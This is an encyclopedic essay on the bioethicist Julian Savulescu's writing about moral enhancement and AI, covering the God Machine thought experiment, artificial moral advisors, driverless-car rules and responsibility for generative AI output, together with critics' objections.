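# Julian Savulescu's writing and positions on artificial intelligence

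## Savulescu's career and his argument about technology and catastrophe, 2002–2014

Julian Savulescu (born 1963) is an Australian philosopher and bioethicist. His writing on artificial intelligence, most of it with co-authors, grew out of an earlier interest in whether technology could make people better. He trained in medicine at Monash University and practised emergency medicine. The philosopher Peter Singer supervised his doctorate, also at Monash, on ethical issues at the end of life. Savulescu took up the Uehiro Chair in Practical Ethics at Oxford in 2002 and founded the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics in 2003. He directed the centre until 2022, and it became the Uehiro Oxford Institute in 2024. In August 2022 he moved to the National University of Singapore, where he heads the Centre for Biomedical Ethics. He still holds the Oxford chair part-time.

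Before he wrote about machines, Savulescu was best known for "procreative beneficence", the claim that parents who can choose among possible children ought to choose the one with the best prospects in life. In a 2015 Nautilus interview, *The Philosopher Who Says We Should Play God*, he said that if a genetic intervention became safe, it would not differ ethically from a better diet or better schooling with the same effect. This view of means underlies procreative beneficence and recurs in his later work.

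Moral enhancement is any deliberate improvement of people's moral motives, judgement or behaviour, whether by education, biology or machines. Moral bioenhancement is moral enhancement through drugs, genetic change or brain stimulation. Savulescu's early work is about biology and weapons, while his later work also involves large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. Fine-tuning is further training of such a model on a smaller, chosen body of material so that its output comes to resemble that material.

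### The argument with Ingmar Persson

In 2008 Savulescu and Ingmar Persson, a philosopher at the University of Gothenburg, published "The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement". Savulescu had otherwise supported cognitive enhancement, which means making people cleverer. They worried that cleverer people would speed up science, which would spread the means of mass killing before anyone was fit to hold them. They made the case at length in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012).

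The argument's first premise is that harming is easier than benefiting. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, illustrate this with driving. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but hardly any will ever get the chance to save as many. Unlike a killer, a rescuer needs a threat to exist and must be in a position to stop it. Harming is also easier because a human life depends on an indefinite number of conditions, and the loss of any one of them can end it. So a killer deprives the victim of a whole future, while a rescuer supplies only one of the many things that future requires.

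The most extreme harm on this scale is what they call Ultimate Harm, which makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever. A superpower could cause it with its nuclear weapons, but no one could do the corresponding good, because no act can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue for ever.

John Harris, a bioethicist at Manchester who was enthusiastic about most other kinds of enhancement, thought this premise plainly false. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) cited Jasper Schuringa, the passenger who overpowered a would-be bomber on a flight to Detroit carrying 290 people in December 2009. He also cited vaccination, which can save millions. Persson and Savulescu replied that chances to save so many people as Schuringa did are extremely rare. They made a rough and generous estimate that the smallpox eradication campaign took ten years to save 300 million lives, and it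 had to reach every country. Someone who released a modified virus in the world's major airports, they argued, could kill as many people far sooner.

They have the better of that exchange, but the premise supports less than it first seems to. It concerns only the opportunity to do harm, not how often people take it or how well others stop them. Persson and Savulescu themselves observe that pilots, doctors and chefs hold hundreds of lives in their hands, and that laws and security measures keep them from abusing their position.

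The second premise is that many more people will be able to destroy the world. A few states acquired that power in the middle of the twentieth century, and Persson and Savulescu write that perhaps millions of people will have it in this century. Even a tiny malevolent fraction of a huge population then becomes intolerable. Harris objected that stupidity and negligence are just as dangerous as malice, and borrowed the figure of the "global village idiot" from the astronomer Martin Rees. Persson and Savulescu accept the point. They claim only that moral improvement is necessary for safety, not that it is enough.

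For most of their history people lived in small groups with simple tools, and could affect only their surroundings and the near future. Persson and Savulescu hypothesise that human moral psychology still fits those conditions, so that altruism and a sense of justice work well within the group but weakly beyond it. Using climate change as an example, Savulescu told Nautilus that farmers in a small community could see a neighbour overgrazing the common land and punish him, but nobody can see their own contribution to global warming in that way. Democracies have the same weakness, since voters who care mostly about people near to them in space and time will tend to elect governments that do the same. Savulescu has called the combination a "Bermuda Triangle" of destructive technology, limited moral nature and a liberal democracy ill-equipped for global problems.

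Persson and Savulescu doubt that education can close the gap. They note how little moral improvement there has been since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, compared with the advance of technology. They argue that this is because goodness takes motivation as well as knowledge. People often fail to do what they know they ought to do, and more knowledge will not solve this problem.

From these premises they concluded that research into moral bioenhancement was urgent. The 2008 paper went further, arguing that if safe, effective moral enhancements were ever developed, they should be compulsory. There was little evidence that this was feasible. They cited twin studies suggesting that the sense of justice is partly genetic, and inferred from differences in empathy between women and men that biomedical means might make men in general more like the more empathetic men. But a trait can have a biological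 basis even if no drug can safely change it, and the 2008 paper itself acknowledged that moral enhancement through biomedical treatment was then possible "only to a very small extent". By 2011 they conceded that the techniques were not imminent and might well arrive too late. They added that it would be all the better if cognitive means proved sufficient.

### Where AI comes into it

In 2011 Persson and Savulescu listed "deployment of artificial intelligence" with biological weapons, nanotechnology and cyberterrorism as things that could give many people the power to destroy life on Earth, but they did not develop the point. The cases they work through are smallpox, ebola and stolen plutonium. The 2008 paper, in the passages Harris quotes, discusses nuclear and biological weapons and closes with a warning about nanotechnology and biotechnology.

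The word "deployment" implies that AI is like a virus or a bomb, a tool that some person misuses. A system that causes a catastrophe through its own aims is a different kind of danger, and better-motivated citizens would be little protection against it, except to the extent that the people building it became more careful. When Nautilus raised the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that AI could wipe out humanity, Savulescu replied, "I think we are the biggest threat to ourselves." But he also said in the same conversation that technology had reached the point of "being runaway", because its power grows exponentially and human control over it does not. Most of his work on AI as a moral adviser came after this period, as did his statements on the risks of AI since ChatGPT.

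### The God Machine

The best-known thought experiment from these years is about a computer used to remedy human wickedness. *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012) introduced it, and *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) later described how it works. The machine monitors the mental states of every human being and can change them within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. It does nothing while people deliberate and choose well, or about lesser wrongs such as petty theft. When it detects that someone is about to decide to commit murder, rape or torture, or has just decided to, it makes that person have a change of heart or forget the idea.

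Persson and Savulescu restrict their argument to grave wrongs because they treat the interference as bad in itself, so only preventing something worse can justify it.

The God Machine would take away people's ability to commit murder, whereas the law forbids murder but leaves people able to commit it and risk the punishment. Persson and Savulescu admit that this goes further than any law, but they deny that it would make everyone unfree, drawing on a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In that case, a mechanism in a person's brain would force them to decide rightly if they were ever about to decide wrongly. The person considers the reasons and decides rightly without help, so the mechanism never acts. They could not have decided otherwise, yet they seem to deserve as much praise as anyone, because their own reasons produced the decision. Most people under the God Machine would be in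 that position all their lives.

The case is meant to isolate the question of whether freedom must always come first. Savulescu and Persson answered in the original paper that the absence of victims would outweigh any freedom lost, a passage quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a 2014 review of the debate. In 2016 they compared the machine with the Christian God. They asked why a machine that blocks atrocities should horrify people when billions are comfortable believing in a being who knows their every thought and could block any atrocity, but never does. They did not expect anyone to build the machine in the foreseeable future, if ever.

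The God Machine, though famous, does not support research on drugs. Persson and Savulescu do not use the term "moral enhancement" for a mechanism that only blocks bad decisions, because it does not strengthen the motivation to act well. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* (2017) makes a similar point using the philosopher Tom Douglas's definition, which requires an enhancement to leave someone with better motives, so an intervention that only restrains a person may not qualify, since they may keep every bad motive they had.

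Savulescu returned to the idea, this time alone, in *To Be Human is to Be Better* (Savulescu and Giannopoulou, 2025), an interview with Phaedra Giannopoulou of the University of Athens. When she asked whether scientists should look into making the machine real, he suggested a more modest device, an ankle bracelet that could detect when an adult was about to have sexual contact with a minor and would immobilise the adult until the police arrived or the child was safe. He called this a technology to embrace, "or at the very least, explore and test", but said it should never stop anyone from going to a protest about immigration.

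The bracelet acts on the body, not the mind, which removes much of what people find repellent in the original. But the thought experiment assumed a machine that makes no mistakes, whereas a real device has to recognise abuse and will sometimes be wrong. In the interview, Savulescu acknowledged that God Machines would be imperfect, as are courts, which jail and execute innocent people, and that a misapplied one could infringe freedom enormously. He took the same view of surveillance. He likes living in Singapore, where there is a great deal of surveillance and little crime, and does not feel burdened by it. He would feel differently about constant monitoring that punished people for crossing an empty road illegally, and he thought that even a reasonable balance "could easily swing the wrong way". He defends the principle and would test the device for a narrow class of crimes, but he does not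 say what error rate he would accept.

### Freedom, science and power

Harris based his main objection on a line from Milton in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argued that someone who cannot do wrong does not choose the good, and that "there is no virtue in doing what you must".

Persson and Savulescu replied with a dilemma. If freedom is compatible with causes fully determining what people do, then an enhancement that causes people to do what they think right more often leaves them as free as a naturally virtuous person. If freedom requires the absence of such causes, then no drug can fully determine what free people do, so the enhancement cannot take their freedom away. This is a good answer for treatments that strengthen sympathy or a sense of justice. It does not cover the God Machine, which removes an ability outright, and there they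 weigh the loss against the harm to victims. Harris said that the machine would stop people learning from their moral mistakes and likened life under it to slavery. In 2016 Persson and Savulescu answered that plenty of smaller wrongs would remain to learn from, and quoted Ivan Karamazov's outburst, in Dostoevsky's novel, against the idea that the knowledge of good and evil is worth a child's torture.

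In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) again asked whether anything that denies people the possibility of autonomously choosing to be good could be a moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu hardly differ from him on that point, given what they say about mechanisms that only block wrongdoing. They disagree with him about why the freedom to fall matters, and *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* finds Harris inconsistent about this. If the freedom matters because virtue depends on it, Frankfurt's case is a serious reply, since a person whose mechanism never fires seems virtuous enough. If having the option is valuable in itself, Frankfurt's case does not answer the objection, and one has to judge how much the option to commit murder is worth, which Savulescu thinks is very little.

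Other objections concerned the role of science. Elizabeth Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, pointed out that the scientific progress Persson and Savulescu fear, sped up by cognitive enhancement, could also make dramatic moral enhancement possible. Harris added that disease and accidents kill people every day, and that faster science would save some of them. Persson and Savulescu answered Fenton in "The Turn for Ultimate Harm" (2011), where they argued for giving special weight to even very slight risks of major catastrophe. They also speculated that technological development became bad on balance about half a century earlier, when it first supplied the means of Ultimate Harm, and would stay so until people could handle those means responsibly. They replied to Harris that they had never asked for science to halt, and that it could continue with part of the effort directed at moral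 bioenhancement.

That settles what they recommend, but it doesn't resolve Fenton's difficulty. If the cure needs more science, the danger grows during the search, and the cure may not arrive in time. *The current debate*, an article sympathetic to Persson and Savulescu, judges their defence largely successful but finds that they did not respond to this point.

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash, thought the discussion of freedom had missed its political side. In *Better Living Through Chemistry* (2013), he uses Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, which holds that a slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment. He argues that people under the God Machine are in the same position. The techniques that stop a murder could control any other motive, so the machine takes away everyone's freedom altogether,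 even that of people who would never hurt anyone. This objection is stronger than Harris's because it concerns who holds power over whom, so Sparrow can accept what Frankfurt's case shows, that an idle mechanism need not undermine a particular decision.

Sparrow also describes a bootstrapping problem, in which people too flawed to manage the technologies they already have would be trusted with one that reshapes motives. An authoritarian government would find it easier to make people docile than good. A society with institutions strong enough to use such a technology safely could probably deal with climate change and weapons through ordinary politics. Sparrow would start with that politics, by addressing inequality and the incentives that reward selfish behaviour.

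Persson and Savulescu's *The Art of Misunderstanding Moral Bioenhancement* (2014) restates the mismatch between technology and moral psychology, and calls for biomedical means alongside traditional ones, "should this turn out to be possible". They came closest to addressing the question of power two years later, when Harris asked who would regulate the God Machine. They suggested that a democratically elected assembly could regularly review the list of acts the machine prevents and add or remove borderline ones. The assembly could never permit the killing or torture of innocent people, or ban certain other acts. If its members were deciding to do either, the machine would interfere with the decision.

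The proposal gives citizens some control but withdraws it at the most important point, since the machine would alter the minds of the legislators who oversee it. Persson and Savulescu defend the limit on the grounds that democracy is fallible, citing Hitler's election in 1933. Norbert Paulo and Jan Christoph Bublitz made a general form of the objection in "How (not) to argue for moral enhancement" (2019). A democratic government draws its legitimacy from the will of its people. If most people are so morally deficient that the state must enhance them, the state is manipulating the will that is supposed to authorise it. Paulo holds that advocating large-scale, partly mandatory enhancement by the state means advocating a non-democratic order. The objection is strongest against the compulsory programme of 2008 and much weaker against enhancement that people choose for themselves, which even Sparrow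 allows may respect a person's autonomy.

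## Artificial intelligence as a moral adviser, 2015–2022

Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, an ethicist at Oxford, proposed a form of moral enhancement that people could choose for themselves and that would not alter their brains. *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence* (2015) described software that would watch for conditions that impair a person's moral judgement, point out biases and recommend what to do based on that person's own values. The software would be a "weak" AI, which processes information for a human decision-maker and has no moral agency of its own.

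### How the 2015 system would work

The philosopher Michał Klincewicz quotes the chapter at length in his critique of it, *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (2016). He describes a design with four parts: a monitor, a prompter, an adviser and an observer. The monitor tracks the user's condition and surroundings. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) suggests that this could include stress, lack of sleep and hormone levels, so that a tired person might put off a decision. The prompter alerts the user to moral questions and possible biases, for instance by suggesting that someone deciding a matter of fairness ignore gender where possible. It can also take the user through questions, such as whether they would feel shame afterwards. The adviser recommends an action, and the observer records what the user does.

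The system calculates its advice with simple arithmetic. The user gives a weight between 0 and 1 to each value on a list that includes not harming others, fairness, legality, family ties and protecting the environment. The system then scores each available action from −1 to 1 on how far it upholds each value, and adjusts the scores by the user's weights. In Savulescu and Maslen's example, a user gives 1 to not harming others, 0.5 to legality and 0 to protecting the environment.

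Suppose this user is a farmer clearing a field, and the system adds up the weighted scores. A permitted weedkiller that would make the neighbours slightly ill might score −0.5 for harm, 1 for legality and −1 for the environment. Its total is (1 × −0.5) + (0.5 × 1) + (0 × −1) = 0. An illegal fire that would hurt nobody might score 1, −1 and −1, for a total of 0.5, so the system recommends the fire. The environmental damage doesn't affect the result because the farmer gave it no weight. The farmer controls only the weights, and the recommendation also depends heavily on how the system scores each option.

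The system would also adjust the weights to match what the user does. If someone acted as though legality mattered more than fairness, it would give legality more weight relative to fairness. This fits badly with the system's purpose of helping people who fall short of their values, because the software may record a lapse as a change in those values.

Savulescu and Maslen offered tailoring as an answer to the common objection that moral enhancement must fail because people cannot agree on a single account of right action. They thought this disagreement, if it is a problem at all, is a problem for some biomedical methods. A drug that made everyone more trusting, for example, would impose one view of how much trust is good, whereas an AI tailored to the user would leave that question to the user. They argued that such an AI would even increase autonomy, since users would have to consider which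 values they endorse and would then get help living by them. But they denied that all values were acceptable, and held that common morality requires "some objective standards".

### The artificial moral advisor

Savulescu developed the idea with Alberto Giubilini, another Oxford philosopher. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu 2017, in print 2018) begins with someone who wants to recycle an empty cup but often picks the wrong bin, because they do not know what the cup is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin end up. Governments make comparable mistakes. Outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which cause more illness and death, did not. In such cases people fail to meet standards they already hold. An artificial moral advisor (AMA), an AI system that advises a person on what to do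 based on moral values, would gather the facts and apply those standards for them.

The model for the AMA is the "ideal observer" from the philosopher Roderick Firth's 1952 theory of what moral statements mean. On one reading, to call an act right is to say that an observer with certain ideal characteristics would approve of it. Critics objected that no human being could have those characteristics. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that software could help people get closer to them, though it would not meet all of Firth's conditions.

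| Firth's condition | What happens to it in the AMA |
|---|---|
| Omniscient about non-moral facts | Dropped: the AMA gathers only the facts that the user's values make relevant |
| Omnipercipient, meaning able to imagine and use all those facts at once | Dropped in the same way, though the AMA would handle far more information than a person can |
| Disinterested | Kept, unless the user tells it to favour someone |
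| Dispassionate | Kept, though it may advise on which emotions suit a situation |
| Consistent | Kept: the same values and facts produce the same advice |
| Otherwise normal, like an average person | The software is not a person, so the human user supplies this part |

Firth's observer is also "absolute", since its verdicts do not refer to what any particular person likes or believes. The AMA's advice is not absolute but always conditional on the user's principles, so two people in the same situation may receive different advice.

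Giubilini and Savulescu call the AMA "*quasi*-relativistic" because they limit the principles it will accept. A panel of moral experts would install "moral filters" to prevent it from, for example, advising anyone to kill or steal. Within those limits, experts could prepare a Catholic or a utilitarian version for people who know which tradition they want to follow but not what it requires. Both men reject ethical relativism. They defend the filters on political grounds, pointing out that liberal societies already enforce tolerance and the protection of life on people who do not share those values.

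Their main worked example is choosing a restaurant. A user wants somewhere close, cheap and reasonably good, and cares about animals. The AMA asks whether other things matter too, such as fair trade or staff pay, and stores the answers. It then looks up each restaurant's location, prices, quality and meat sources, and ranks the options by how well they meet the user's criteria. If the user's partner is vegetarian, it can take that into account. The user sees the ranking and decides. An app from the Humane Eating Project, an American group, already did part of this. The software needs no moral insight in this example, because the user decides how much animal welfare matters before the search begins.

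### Reflective equilibrium and emotion

Giubilini and Savulescu count it as a strength of the AMA that its advice will sometimes strike the user as wrong. They appeal to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state a person reaches by adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. Suppose a user wants to be altruistic in a utilitarian way, and the AMA recommends giving half of their income to charity. The user might settle on a third, and come to see large donations as a duty after previously thinking they went beyond it. This is narrow reflective equilibrium, which stays within one moral outlook. The user might instead decide that utilitarianism is too demanding and weigh it against other theories, which is wide reflective equilibrium. One possible result is the "easy rescue" utilitarianism that Savulescu had defended elsewhere,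 which requires people to do the most good only if the sacrifice is not too great.

Unwelcome advice matters so much because the user has little else to check the system against. Giubilini and Savulescu admit that users would assess the advice by the same criteria that produced it. Rawls also did not supply a procedure that a programmer could copy. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a later attempt to build an adviser from several language models. Its 20 steps record where intuition conflicts with principle and how the system adjusts its judgement, and it leaves a human to challenge or revise the reasons.

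Firth's critics had also objected that an observer without emotions lacks something essential to morality. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that emotions stand in for calculations people have no time to make and draw attention to things that may matter morally, but do both unreliably. For instance, people who are easily disgusted are more likely to condemn homosexuality, though their disgust need not correspond to anything morally relevant. The AMA could do the calculations itself and flag whatever matters by the user's own standards.

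The AI adviser could not replace the feeling of approval that may be part of accepting a moral judgement, and emotions also motivate people to act. The authors suggest adding sensors to help with this. Low blood glucose correlates with aggression between spouses, so a device that measured it might advise someone to postpone an argument. They also mention neurofeedback, in which people learn to alter their brain activity by watching a display of it, but concede that this research is at an early stage. The sensors are the most speculative part of the proposal and the only part that directly addresses people who know what is right and do not do it.

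### Bad principles and weak motives

Klincewicz tests the 2015 design on an imaginary racist named John, a white American who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and does not report it. The monitor tells John that the victim is Chinese, which he takes as a reason to do nothing. The prompter tells him that the officer is breaking the law, and he finds an excuse. John has given justice and benevolence the maximum weight, so the adviser recommends reporting the officer. He ignores the recommendation because he thinks Chinese people do not count in the same way. Klincewicz concludes that a system tied so closely to its user's values has no normative role, meaning that it cannot give John reasons that might change what he does.

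Klincewicz would replace it with a system that generates arguments from uncontroversial premises, using Kantian, utilitarian or other moral theories to show John why he ought to report the abuse. He also hopes to exploit people's sometimes undeserved trust in automated systems. He denies that this would be manipulation, because the system would persuade John with reasons and leave the decision to him. But if an argument succeeds because John trusts machines too much, its reasons alone have not persuaded him.

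The example is a weaker objection than it looks, because the adviser gives John the right recommendation and he refuses it. Klincewicz admits that John would probably resist the arguments too, though he would at least have to face the contradiction. In *AI Moral Enhancement*, Volkman and Gabriels (2023) partly defend neutral advisers against Klincewicz, arguing that someone whose values are broadly sound can still improve by becoming better informed and more consistent. Anyone who thinks this useless must assume that people are not even on the way to being moral, and such people could improve only by obeying the machine.

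Giubilini and Savulescu accept that, without filters, the AMA would serve a psychopath as well as a saint. Filters against killing and stealing would stop the worst advice, but a user could still give fairness a weight of zero and get help being consistently selfish. Giubilini and Savulescu hope the AMA could also show users the full consequences of their actions, suggest other values and report what admired moral leaders did in similar situations. Ideally, they write, it would be an adviser and "perhaps even persuader".

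This brings them close to Klincewicz's position, and they face what Volkman and Gabriels call a deep dilemma. A neutral system preserves pluralism but can improve people only a little. Steering people towards particular values depends on the assumption that the system's designers know which values are correct, and users who disagree can only obey the system or carry on as before.

The filters also have problems. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, point out that a rule against racial discrimination could block a user who wants to support minority-owned businesses, and that a rule against violence gives the wrong answer when someone has to tackle an armed attacker. Giubilini and Savulescu had already argued that such exceptions are rare, and that users would know not to consult the AMA about killing. Their argument is reasonable for killing but less convincing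 for discrimination, where principles often conflict in ordinary life.

The problem of motivation is harder for Savulescu to set aside, because he and Persson had based their case for moral bioenhancement on the claim that people often know what they ought to do but fail to do it. An adviser mostly supplies knowledge. It can help people who already want to act well, but the malevolent few who might cause Ultimate Harm have no reason to use it. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that opponents of biomedical methods should find the AMA hard to reject, because it is an external tool, like a computer, that people can decide not to use. They do not claim that it is preferable to moral bioenhancement. Their argument is a good one for allowing the AMA, but it does not address the danger that made moral enhancement seem urgent.

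### Objections from moral psychology

Yuxin Liu and her colleagues at Edinburgh doubt that people have the stable values the AMA needs as its starting point. They cite research suggesting that people construct their moral preferences as they need them, so the same person weighs the same considerations differently in different situations. A single event can also change what someone cares about, and their example is watching the video of George Floyd's murder. They think this flexibility is often useful and that the AMA wrongly treats it as a fault. They argue that an adviser able to follow all these shifts would amount to artificial general intelligence.

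They published this a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and the technical part of the objection has weakened since. It was also a little unfair to the original proposal, in which the AMA can ask users which criteria they want to apply on a given occasion. The philosophical part remains, because when a user's judgement changes within a week, the system has to treat the change either as an error to correct or as a new value to respect, and the user's statements may not settle which it is.

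Liu and colleagues also argue that people will judge the AMA's advice with the same biases it is meant to help them overcome. They expect people to accept information that suits their outlook and find fault with the rest, a pattern called motivated reasoning, and cite studies that found it in responses to AI recommendations. The AMA would then become a form of "self-reinforcing cheerleading". A version that learned from which advice its users accepted could worsen this by gradually offering them more of what they already believed.

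One reply is that motivated reasoning also affects how people respond to friends, priests and books, so it does not make the AMA worse than other sources of advice. But Giubilini and Savulescu rely on unwelcome advice to make users reconsider, which is the advice users are most likely to dismiss. The objection is therefore stronger against their claims about reflective equilibrium than against the restaurant finder, where the user has asked for facts and has little motive to reject them.

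### Training judgement instead of replacing it

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers argued in 2020 that the AMA makes its users too passive. Once users have chosen their values, they need only accept or reject the result, without understanding how it follows from those values. If the machine broke down, they might be no better at moral reasoning than before they used it. Lara and Deckers proposed a "Socratic assistant" that would question users about their evidence, concepts and logic, and let them reach the answer themselves. Lara developed the idea in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021), and argued that earlier AI proposals, like moral bioenhancement, neglected autonomy.

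Savulescu's proposals contain more dialogue than this criticism allows. The 2015 prompter asks questions, and the AMA shows ranked alternatives and helps people work out what their values are. Savulescu and Maslen also recognised that users might defer to the machine instead of reflecting more deeply. Much of the work in the paper's examples is finding facts, such as which bin takes paper cups, and looking these up doesn't make anyone a worse moral reasoner. But Lara and Deckers are right about decisions where the difficulty is weighing one value against another, because a person who delegates the weighing gets no practice at it.

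Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, connect this worry with the one about motivation. They argue that inspiring people to act morally improves their motives, while telling them what to do does not. They would design moral advisers to inspire users rather than act as authorities.

Volkman and Gabriels mainly criticise the idea of AI as an oracle that delivers correct moral answers. They argue that people could not check such a machine without already knowing the answers, and that relying on it would weaken their judgement until they could no longer notice its mistakes. Volkman and Gabriels recognise that Giubilini and Savulescu do not propose an oracle, but think the pair still assume too much by taking for granted that speed and consistency are improvements and by basing the AMA on an ideal observer theory that most philosophers do not accept. They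 mention Rosa Parks, who broke the law by refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Anger at injustice drove the movement that followed, and an adviser that followed existing norms might have held it back.

The point about Firth's theory is easy to answer, because the AMA does not need the theory to be true. Someone who rejects it as an account of what "wrong" means can still want well-informed, impartial advice. The Parks example is harder to answer. The AMA could recommend anger at a deep injustice, as Giubilini and Savulescu say, but only if the user's principles, or an alternative the system suggests, already identify the injustice.

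Volkman and Gabriels also find the Socratic assistant too bland, since the real Socrates had opinions and was not "a neutral librarian". They propose several AI mentors, such as a virtual Epictetus and a virtual Confucius, each trained in one tradition, that would argue with each other and with the user. This would give people practice in moral argument but would not help them make an immediate practical choice, such as which bin to use.

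### Whether machines could matter morally

All these proposals treat the adviser as a tool. Clarke and Savulescu (2021) consider whether a machine's own interests could count in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, the opening chapter of a book they edited with Hazem Zohny. They argue that full moral status, the equal standing that people usually attribute to ordinary adult humans, cannot depend on belonging to a species, partly because an AI would belong to none. If future machines had very sophisticated cognitive capacities, they write, there would intuitively be "a compelling case" for giving at least some of them full moral status. They also think a being could have a higher status than humans do. They report wide disagreement among philosophers over which capacities matter.

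### Driverless cars and collective reflective equilibrium

In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) ask how policymakers should arrive at a rule for driverless cars that must either hit a pedestrian or endanger their passengers. An adviser can give different people different answers about what to eat for lunch, but a rule for driverless cars also governs people who had no part in choosing it.

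They start from the Moral Machine study, in which Edmond Awad and colleagues collected over 40 million data points on whom a driverless car should spare. People around the world preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for saving people of high social status, people of healthy weight, and women. The strength of these preferences varied by region. In the mainly Asian cluster of countries, sparing people who obeyed the law mattered more than sparing the young.

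Savulescu and colleagues reject programming cars to follow the strongest preferences. The study did not ask about ethnicity, but other research has found that some people would discriminate by race in such dilemmas, and policy should ignore that preference however strong. Mood and the wording of a question also affect people's answers.

Harris, Savulescu's old opponent on moral enhancement, called the Moral Machine work "useless" and would look to moral theory instead. Savulescu and his co-authors reply that moral theories conflict. If either five people or one must die, a utilitarian would save the five, some deontologists would think it wrong to divert the danger onto the one, and a strict egalitarian might toss a coin to give all six an equal chance. Theories also rest partly on the intuitions of philosophers, a small and unusual group who are susceptible to framing too. Savulescu and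 his co-authors add a democratic argument that public support for a policy is some reason to adopt it.

Savulescu and colleagues also reject letting owners program their own cars, though this might seem a natural extension of the AMA. In an earlier survey of about 2,000 responses, 76 per cent of participants wanted cars to save the most lives. When asked what they would buy, they rated a car that protected them and their families 50 out of 100, and one that would sacrifice them 19. If everyone bought the protective car, everyone would face more danger. They conclude that governments should set the rules, and may offer incentives or "even" coerce buyers who resist. The pluralism of the AMA therefore does not extend to choices that put other people at risk.

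Their alternative applies reflective equilibrium to a whole society. Survey data inform deliberation aimed at coherence between public attitudes, behaviour and competing ethical principles. An intuition counts as evidence, and counts for more if people in different cultures share it, but it stops counting if it turns out to come from prejudice. They would give public attitudes much more influence where reasonable people disagree than where there is ethical consensus. On this reasoning, the preference for saving more lives can help to decide policy, because it is widely shared and ethical theories conflict, but the preference for saving people of high status should not, because it contradicts the equal standing of persons, which many of those theories accept.

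Judging an intuition to be prejudiced requires a prior view about what is morally relevant, and that view will depend partly on intuitions. Savulescu returned to the method in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (2025), where he said that deliberators should sometimes change the theory and sometimes the intuition, but that it was not yet clear how to decide which. Until this is resolved, two committees could start with the same survey and theories but write different rules for the same car.

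## Language models, responsibility and personalised moral advice since 2022

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The following February, Savulescu (2023) published *The Petrov dilemma*, an op-ed in the Singapore newspaper The Straits Times. It proposed three rules for dealing with such technology and illustrated them with the case of Stanislav Petrov. *Will it take a catastrophe to wake us to AI's dangers?* (Cuthbertson, 2025) recounts the case. Petrov was on duty at a Soviet radar station on the night of 26 September 1983 when five intercontinental missiles appeared on his screen. Protocol required him to alert his superiors, who might have retaliated. He did not report an attack, and the missiles turned out to be a computer error.

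The rules are to think first, take responsibility and act ethically. According to *Working to make IT right* (2023), a feature in the university's alumni magazine, The AlumNUS, they rely on people's ability to question assertions and accept responsibility for using new technologies. Savulescu holds people responsible for doing nothing when they could have acted, so Petrov was as responsible for not picking up the phone as he would have been for picking it up. Acting ethically means, at its simplest, adding value to other people's lives.

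In *ETHICS of AI/LLMs inc ChatGPT*, an undated set of lecture slides, Savulescu also argues that what Petrov did and its consequences matter, not whether he acted out of fear or doubt. Similarly, he argues that whether anyone can interpret an AI system's workings matters only if it affects outcomes. This reasoning is too hasty for a single decision, because Petrov could not know that the alarm was false, and the same choice on the same evidence might have ended badly. Outcomes are a better test of systems that people use thousands of times, for which Savulescu recommends randomised trials and continuing audits.

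The op-ed is optimistic about ChatGPT. Savulescu thought the chatbot might eventually surpass human creativity, and that its many mistakes and false claims would presumably disappear. The longer-term risks he listed were threats to privacy, large-scale bias, plagiarism, the displacement of workers and of human creativity, deception and malicious use. He suggested labels and watermarks as a remedy for plagiarism. He did not list loss of human control or extinction, and the interview he and Giannopoulou published in 2025 does not address superintelligence.

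He also asked ChatGPT whether it is right to kill one person to save five. The answer included both the case for saving more lives and the autonomy of the person who would die, and described the matter as subjective. Savulescu objected that driverless cars require a definite position, since someone has to choose a rule, give reasons for it and program it consistently. One answer from an early chatbot is weak evidence of what language models can do. But a more decisive answer would not have satisfied him, because he thinks "to be human is to make your own ethical decisions".

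### Credit and blame

Philosophers had already written a good deal about "responsibility gaps", cases in which nobody seems to be to blame for harm that an AI system does. *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2023, examines who deserves the credit when a language model produces something good. Sebastian Porsdam Mann and Brian Earp were joint first authors, and Savulescu was the last of the 14 authors.

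"Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry", a 2023 paper that Savulescu co-wrote, argues that credit and blame have different conditions. People deserve blame for a harm if they were reckless or negligent, even if they meant no harm and made no effort. To deserve credit for a good result, they must have made an effort, shown some talent or given something up. A language model removes much of the effort but not the duty to check. Someone who publishes false claims that a model generated in seconds is therefore to blame for them, while a student who hands in an excellent generated essay deserves little credit. The condition on credit comes from Savulescu's earlier work with Hannah Maslen on human enhancement, which raises the same question about athletes who use technology to perform better.

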